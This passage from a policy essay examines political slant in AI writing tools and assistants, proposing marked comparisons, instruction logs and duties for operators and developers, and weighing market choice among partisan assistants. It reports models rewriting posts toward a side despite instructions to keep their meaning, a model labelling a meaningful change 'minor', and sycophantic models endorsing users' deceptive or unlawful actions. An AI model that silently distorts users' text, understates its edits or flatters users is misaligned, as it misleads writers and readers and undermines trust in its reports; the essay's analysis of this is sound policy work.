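A test describes the average rewrite, whereas a marked comparison would show writers what the tool had done to their own post. In one of Tsirtsis and colleagues' examples, someone had written "Liberals do not like that @realDonaldTrump is moving up in the polls". Two hashtags followed, one with Trump's slogan and one about a wall with Mexico. A Ministral model improved the post, under the usual instruction to keep its meaning. A comparison of the two versions could look like this:

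| Draft | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberals do not like" | "Critics can't ignore" | Liberals' dislike becomes a reluctant admission by unnamed critics |
| "moving up in the polls" | "remains strong", because "Americans keep choosing him to lead" | A claim about a recent rise becomes a broader claim that the author never made |
| Nothing | A "bright" path built on "shared dreams, values, and victory" | New endorsement |
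| Hashtag about a wall with Mexico | Nothing | The only policy in the post disappears |

The classifiers scored the draft at 0.71 for support for Trump and the rewrite at 0.98. A check only for reversals would pass this rewrite, because both scores are favourable. A check that limited movement to 0.1 would stop it, but the author would not learn why from a warning that the post had become "more favourable". With the comparison, the author could keep the first line, delete the endorsement and restore the hashtag. If they liked the new version, they could publish it knowing what they were endorsing.

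Word processors already mark changes, and *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor that shows the original beside the AI's proposal, asks for confirmation and stores every accepted version. Marking each altered word would help little with the Trump post, because the model replaced nearly every word. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a set of changes, such as one formula instead of 500 highlighted cells. A similar diff for writing would show, for example, that the tool had added a claim. People who tried the spreadsheet version said that seeing the formula made checking manageable. A change of tone, though, is harder to describe exactly than a formula.

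It isn't clear that marks would work where disclaimers failed. Unlike disclaimers, they point to the sentence that changed, but they take time to read, and many people use these tools to save time. An "accept all" button could make the marks pointless. The model's description of the changes can also understate them. In Kaliutau's test, DeepSeek detected the change from "often" to "always" but labelled it minor and approved the passage. The comparison should therefore always show both wordings, as Kaliutau recommends, not only a summary.

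### Changing what the tool offers

An autocomplete tool could be required to offer suggestions from more than one side. If someone typed "The minimum wage should", the tool would show one ending in favour of a rise and one against, in random order. The autocomplete experiments compared one-sided tools with no tool, so they didn't test whether this would help. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because suggestions interrupted people while they were still working out what they thought, and two suggestions would take longer to read than one. Someone must also decide which sides deserve a suggestion. The duty makes little sense for a rewrite button, since a person who has already argued against a rise hasn't asked for the opposing case. It is better suited to summaries and "explain" buttons, whose users want context.

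Fewer and shorter suggestions might be a simpler protection. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) makes a suggestion only when the writer asks, limits it to one sentence and shows it in grey until the writer accepts it. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions people express. This design would be inexpensive, though some users would miss automatic suggestions.

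A stricter rule would require tools to switch off suggestions on contested topics and correct only spelling and grammar. LinkedIn has gone further by replacing its rewriter with a proofreader for every subject. Its product chief said the company was keeping some AI help because users "feel more confident running their posts through AI", according to Tubefilter (2026). Weaker writers would lose the most under such a rule. In the British study, AI raised apparent confidence by 18 points for people whose own text sounded hesitant, and by under 3 points for those who already sounded sure.

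The switch would also need a list of contested topics, and drawing up that list is a political decision. If the topic detector recognised posts against abortion more reliably than posts in favour, opponents of abortion would lose writing help more often. People could also get around the switch by pasting their drafts into an outside assistant. Because models change arguments even in grammar mode, the operator would have to restrict which edits the software can apply, for instance by offering each correction separately.

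Users could instead set the viewpoint themselves. The rewriting test, which used ideological instructions, showed that this is technically easy. But with a single political setting, someone who is conservative on tax and liberal on abortion would get the wrong help on one of them. Asking users for their position on every topic would be more accurate, but it would give the operator a detailed record of each user's politics. Most people probably wouldn't change the setting, so the default would matter more than the option to change it.

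A setting that limits how much the tool may change avoids these problems. It could range from correcting only spelling to redrafting the whole text, and the British results suggest that lighter edits would distort less. The operator wouldn't need to know anyone's opinions.

### Keeping a record of instructions

Writing tools should also have the change log that Neumann and colleagues proposed for system prompts, with the old and new wording of each instruction. This takes little extra work, since software teams routinely keep such histories. The log would be much more useful if it included the results of the position test before and after each change, because an instruction's wording can look harmless, as that of X's guideline did.

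A record of a tool's instructions should also include the model version and any further training, because the instructions alone would not show a switch to a different model. The software should make the entries automatically, and an auditor could compare the record with the running system.

### Where the duties should differ

The case for applying the full set of duties is strongest for large social platforms, because their tools change posts that many people read and answer, and because they can afford to test those tools. A small forum that rents a standard writing tool could rely on the supplier's test results, unless it adds its own political instructions.

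Office software raises a different problem, because the employer chooses it and staff may be unable to refuse it. A company can reasonably want its press releases to follow a house position, but it has no good reason to apply the same setting to an employee's complaint or a message to a trade union. The software should show staff any viewpoint instruction their employer has added and let them turn it off for their own messages. When staff use AI on an employer's behalf, EU law already makes the employer responsible for labelling deepfakes and certain public-interest texts, according to the European Commission's guidelines.

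School essays are usually meant to have students work out an argument, so even a perfectly balanced suggestion can do harm. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared how 86 university students revised their essays with how three models revised the same drafts. The students' changes were small and went in different directions, while the models' changes were large and mostly went the same way. In a separate experiment, people who used a model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no model. They chose to use it that way, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with.

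Schools could buy tools that comment on a draft without rewriting it. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a tool that highlights places where an edit might help and gives a one-word clue when the writer points at one, so the student still has to write the sentence. The school or supplier has to bear the duty, because the European Commission treats homework as personal use, and students therefore have no obligations under the AI Act.

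Near an election, operators should test drafts that praise and criticise each candidate and ballot measure more often than usual. They could also freeze non-urgent changes to instructions for the last few weeks, but they would have to test first because a freeze would lock in any existing slant. They would still need to correct a wrong polling date immediately and record the change. Switching off suggestions about candidates is also easier to justify for three weeks than permanently.

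### When the operator and developer are different companies

The operator should have the main duty to users, because it writes the instructions, designs the button and can test the finished product. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses can't check every tool they build. But an operator can't fix a slant that comes from the model's training, and changing supplier may not help, since the three models in the British study distorted text to almost the same degree. Reranking relied on ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs, and few small operators could collect that many.

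Developers should therefore test their models on rewriting as well as on political questions, give operators the results and warn them before changing a model. They could also sell a reranking service. The Commission's guidelines take a similar but smaller step for AI marks by encouraging model developers to build in features that help other companies comply.

When a tool fails, the operator can run the same drafts with its own instructions and then with plain ones. If the slant disappears under the plain instructions, the operator's instructions caused it, and the operator should rewrite them. If the slant remains, the developer should have to help fix it, and the operator should limit the tool to proofreading in the meantime. Sometimes the instructions and the model will cause the slant together, as when a vague phrase such as "make it more engaging" brings out a tendency in the model.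 The operator should still act first, because it can change the phrase the same day.

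## Assistants with different politics: choice as a remedy

People who want to leave AI viewpoints to the market hope assistants will work like newspapers. A country can live with a conservative paper and a liberal one because readers know which is which and can buy either. Similarly, users would pick an assistant whose outlook suited them, a company that hid a slant would risk losing customers, and rivals would have an incentive to publicise each other's failures. No official would have to decide what counts as balanced. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF use the newspaper comparison against the FTC's draft, arguing that nobody would accept a federal agency that made newspapers carry disclaimers about their editorial line. They say the companies' differing slogans already help consumers choose.

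Choice between assistants appeals most where each political side distrusts the AI company owners on the other. According to Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), Vice President JD Vance says that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy objects that Vance seems to make an exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In a working market, Vance's supporters could use Grok and Molloy's readers could avoid it without a new law.

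For choice to work as a remedy, users must be able to see how assistants differ, which is hard without large matched tests. Newspapers are easier to compare because each paper prints the same text for everyone and critics can read it, while an assistant answers each user in private. Switching assistants must also be inexpensive and easy, with little loss of history, and the products must differ in their answers, not just in their advertising.

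### The market in 2026

Grok, now offered by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is the only assistant with both a political selling point and a large audience. About 117 million people used its features in March 2026, up from about 89 million a month at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Social Media Today calculates that only about 21% of X's roughly 550 million users use Grok. Fortune (2026) puts the share of Grok users who pay at 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025, and reports that only 3% of businesses in one tracker's data had adopted xAI's products.

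Grok Bot, a newer product that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, is growing faster. It launched in August 2026 and had 800,000 paid weekly users by October, twice as many as in September (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*). SpaceX says businesses are the fastest-growing group of customers and use Grok for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. None of that work requires a political outlook, so Grok's growth is weak evidence of demand for its politics.

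Gab, a right-wing social network, offers an assistant called Arya. Gab's founder presents Christian AI as an answer to a Silicon Valley "monopoly" (Torba, in *Shaping the AI Narrative*). The advocacy group Blue Square Alliance notes that Gab has published nothing about how it trained or moderated the model. Myers and Thompson (2025), in *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*, describe Arya and a similar chatbot, Enoch, as products for right-wing consumers, with answers designed to promote Christian nationalism.

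Truth Social, President Trump's social network, added an AI search tool in August 2025. 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity* quotes the parent company's chief executive as saying the tool would make the site a more vital part of the "Patriot Economy". The search company Perplexity supplies the engine, and Truth Social decides how to customise it. There seem to be no reliable usage figures for this tool or for Arya or Enoch.

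No openly left-wing assistant appears to have a similar public profile, perhaps because the mainstream ones already lean that way. DeepSeek comes closest to a national assistant with a distinct outlook because of how its models treat China's authorities, but the company doesn't use that outlook as a selling point.

Companies whose assistants have different politics can still do business with each other. Osmonbekov reports that much of the revenue growth in SpaceX's AI division came from leasing data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A small company that wanted to launch an assistant with different politics would probably have to rent computing power, or a whole model, from firms like these.

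### Does the slant match the marketing?

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions from the large survey of perceived slant, limiting answers to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The table shows the results alongside those from political quizzes that Brookings gave to earlier versions of the models in 2025. The percentages for the Post's test come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

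| Assistant | What its maker promises | Quizzes, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | "Christian values and conservative principles" | Strongly conservative on both | 50% |
| Grok | "Truth-seeking" and anti-"woke" | Moved right on one, "establishment liberal" on the other | 40% |
| Truth Social's AI search | A part of the "Patriot Economy" | Left-leaning on both | Not tested |
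| ChatGPT | Objective by default | Left-leaning | 80% |
| Claude | Equal treatment of political viewpoints | Newest version mostly refused to answer | 43% |
| Gemini | Balance, favouring no ideology | Refused to answer | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The test covered 30 topics, so the gap between Grok and Arya amounts to about three answers and could easily be due to chance. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

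OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context than the 30-word limit allowed. Such a limit does push a model towards choosing a side, but Gemini still gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

Arya's results are the hardest to reconcile. When Brookings made it choose from a list of options, it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, and landed at the far right of the Pew scale. When the Post let it write freely, half its answers made only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. The Post also supplied its own system prompt, so if Gab normally adds conservative instructions to Arya's prompt, the test may have left them out. Or Arya may be only superficially conservative. Brookings asked each question three times, and Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, which could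 make it unreliable for people who want a conservative assistant. It also sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

Truth Social's search tool cites conservative sources but doesn't give conservative answers, so a user who judged its slant by its sources would be badly wrong. When Axios put seven questions to the tool and to Perplexity's public site, the answers were mostly similar, but they shared no sources (Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025)). Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven Truth Social answers. Axios disclosed that Trump's company was suing it for defamation at the time, but Brookings found the same pattern. Many of the citations had little to do with the question. For example, when asked about public broadcasting, the tool cited articles about Trump at the United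 Nations and about the Chinese Communist Party.

### A lean is cheap, but precise control is not

In 2023, David Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model into RightWingGPT, a demonstration chatbot with conservative views, and reported that the computing cost less than $300. He later wrote that moving a model to a chosen political position takes "only modest [computing] and a low volume of customized training data", as quoted by Mind Matters (2024). Writing a political instruction into a system prompt costs even less than fine-tuning. Before the 2024 election, The New York Times made liberal and conservative chatbots from posts on Reddit and Parler, according to an extract on beSpacific.

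These low costs are the best argument for a market solution. A church, a union or a political party could offer its members an assistant without training a model from scratch. But it would be making small changes to a model that already has leanings, and it might not be able to predict which of those leanings would remain.

Even Musk, who controls the whole process, has struggled to steer Grok's politics. In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times analysis, summarised by FlowingData (2025), found that by 11 July, after xAI's changes, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but left on about a third, mostly social issues such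 as abortion and discrimination.

In the Post's test a year later, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public position and suspects that someone intervened on that topic. One answer is weak evidence of intervention. But if The Decoder is right, a customer who wants a conservative assistant may get the owner's views on the few subjects he cares about most and the usual lean of the training text on the rest.

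### One assistant, many outlooks

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed making the default ChatGPT as neutral as possible and letting users personalise it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. Users could then get a different outlook without giving up a familiar product or its memory of past conversations.

But one company would then write both the conservative and the progressive version, so the two could hardly check each other. If it wrote a weak conservative profile, conservatives might not find out what a better one would look like. Letting outside groups write the profiles would help, and would be cheap for the reasons above. Most people would probably still keep the default, though, as with similar settings in writing tools.

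Models already adapt to a user's wording, which works like a hidden setting. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT with invented personas and repeated the main analysis on Grok. They found that the assistant adopts the user's framing, then looked for the same pattern in a collection of real conversations. A visible setting would at least be more honest, because the user would know about it. The pattern also complicates the newspaper comparison, because the answers two people with opposite politics get from one product may differ more than the answers one person gets from two products.

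### How people respond to agreement

People like assistants that agree with them, but they learn less from such assistants. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK chat for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 told to argue for or against one of five propositions, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership. Participants gave their opinions before and after the chat.

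Participants found the assistant more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion. The effect was consistent but modest. The correlation between participants' opinions and their trust was 0.29 for the assistant arguing in favour and −0.24 for the one arguing against, so opinions explained only about 6% to 8% of the variation in trust.

Participants also rated the agreeing assistant as more persuasive, but their opinions moved more when the assistant disagreed with them. The average shift was about 0.2 points towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, so lack of room to move explains little of the difference. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because people who happen to give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like persuasion by an opponent. The experiment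 had no group that skipped the conversation, so it could not separate this effect from persuasion.

On this evidence, someone who picks an assistant because they share its politics is picking the one least likely to change their mind. But people may want agreement less than it seems. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers who ran the survey behind the Post's questions, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. Eder and colleagues didn't offer a neutral assistant, so both results could be true if people like neutrality best, agreement second and opposition least. The answers people prefer in a survey may still differ from those that keep them using an assistant every day.

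A harder problem for the market is that people tend to overlook a slant they agree with, as already seen with autocomplete. PsyPost describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Customers like these, trying to avoid bias, would choose an assistant that flatters them over one that challenges them.

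Developers may already be responding to that incentive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The models were mostly judging conduct, so the results show a general habit of agreeing with users rather than a political one.

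*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment published in August, tested the effects of slant and flattery separately. Participants received AI search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The results were written in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

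People who already knew about ranked-choice voting resisted both. People who believed machines are especially reliable were more susceptible to the slant, but those who trusted AI in general were less so, which is surprising and deserves another test. The choice of topic matters more for policy, because hardly anyone would pick an assistant for its position on ranked-choice voting, and newcomers to the subject have no opinion to compare with the answer. Competition is likely to be weakest on obscure questions like this, where slant had the largest effect.

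### Who gets to choose

Many people choose the chatbot they use. About a quarter of American adults now use one every day, and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections*. These users can try a rival in a few minutes, usually for free.

Other tools come bundled with a product or are chosen by someone else. X users get Grok, Truth Social users get its AI search, and office workers get whatever their employer bought. People who choose a phone for its camera or price get its assistant too. DiResta notes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Truth Social's AI exists entirely within the platform. People can ignore a built-in tool, as about four in five X users do with Grok. That protects them from Grok's answers but not from posts that other people wrote or rewrote with AI. More competition between assistants would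 not give readers of a slanted post any say in which tool its writer used.

Switching assistants may also get harder. Someone who only asks questions can switch at once, but an agent like Grok Bot works across a customer's email, accounts and invoices. A business that relied on it would need a strong reason to switch, and a mild political slant probably wouldn't be enough.

Switching assistants also helps only if the new one answers differently, and the rewriting tests showed that models from different makers often lean the same way. Models can also lean the same way because they draw on the same sources. In the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026, researchers gave five models from three companies the policy views of imaginary voters and asked which party to support. Stanford APARC reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning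 voters, which the researchers attribute to the information AI systems can access. A voter who asked another company's model for a second opinion would probably have received the same advice.

Gemini's scores show that this sameness isn't inevitable, but they also suggest that market pressure is weak. If people prefer balanced answers and one large company supplies them, its competitors have a reason to copy it. Yet Hall said he "would have thought the other models had caught up". Most customers probably choose an assistant for its price, speed and coding skill, and accept whatever politics come with it.

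### Would it divide people further?

Brookings rejects partisan alternatives because they would "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". Some of the evidence supports this. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a neutral, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used. If Democrats chose the liberal version and Republicans the conservative one, the same influence would push them apart.

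The same persuasive power could also bring people together if they sometimes consulted the other side's assistant. Before the 2024 presidential election, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But those people were in an experiment, and few Harris supporters are likely to download Arya to hear opposing arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist a chatbot they believe is biased against their party, so an openly partisan assistant would also lose some of its influence over opponents.

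*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the most direct response to the worry about division. Participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice, and did not seek out AI advice on the tasks where it was more polarising. The advice had a stronger depolarising effect on people who used AI more often outside the experiment. Choosing advice for a task in an experiment is different from choosing an assistant to consult about politics for years, but this study measures what people choose, which most of the others don't.

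The prediction that partisan assistants will split the public depends on large numbers of people picking an assistant for its politics and staying with it, which nobody has shown will happen. So far the openly partisan products are small or inconsistent, and Grok's customers seem to want other things from it. A few widely used assistants that lean the same way are a more immediate concern than a different assistant for each party.

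Competition policy could give users more real choice without any official judging an assistant's answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call concentration in the AI industry a genuine concern and a matter for competition enforcement. It would help to require phone makers and the largest social networks to let users replace the built-in assistant with a rival's and transfer their saved preferences to it. Companies would object that outside models create security risks and extra costs. That objection has some force for an agent that can read private messages, but much less for a button that explains a public post.
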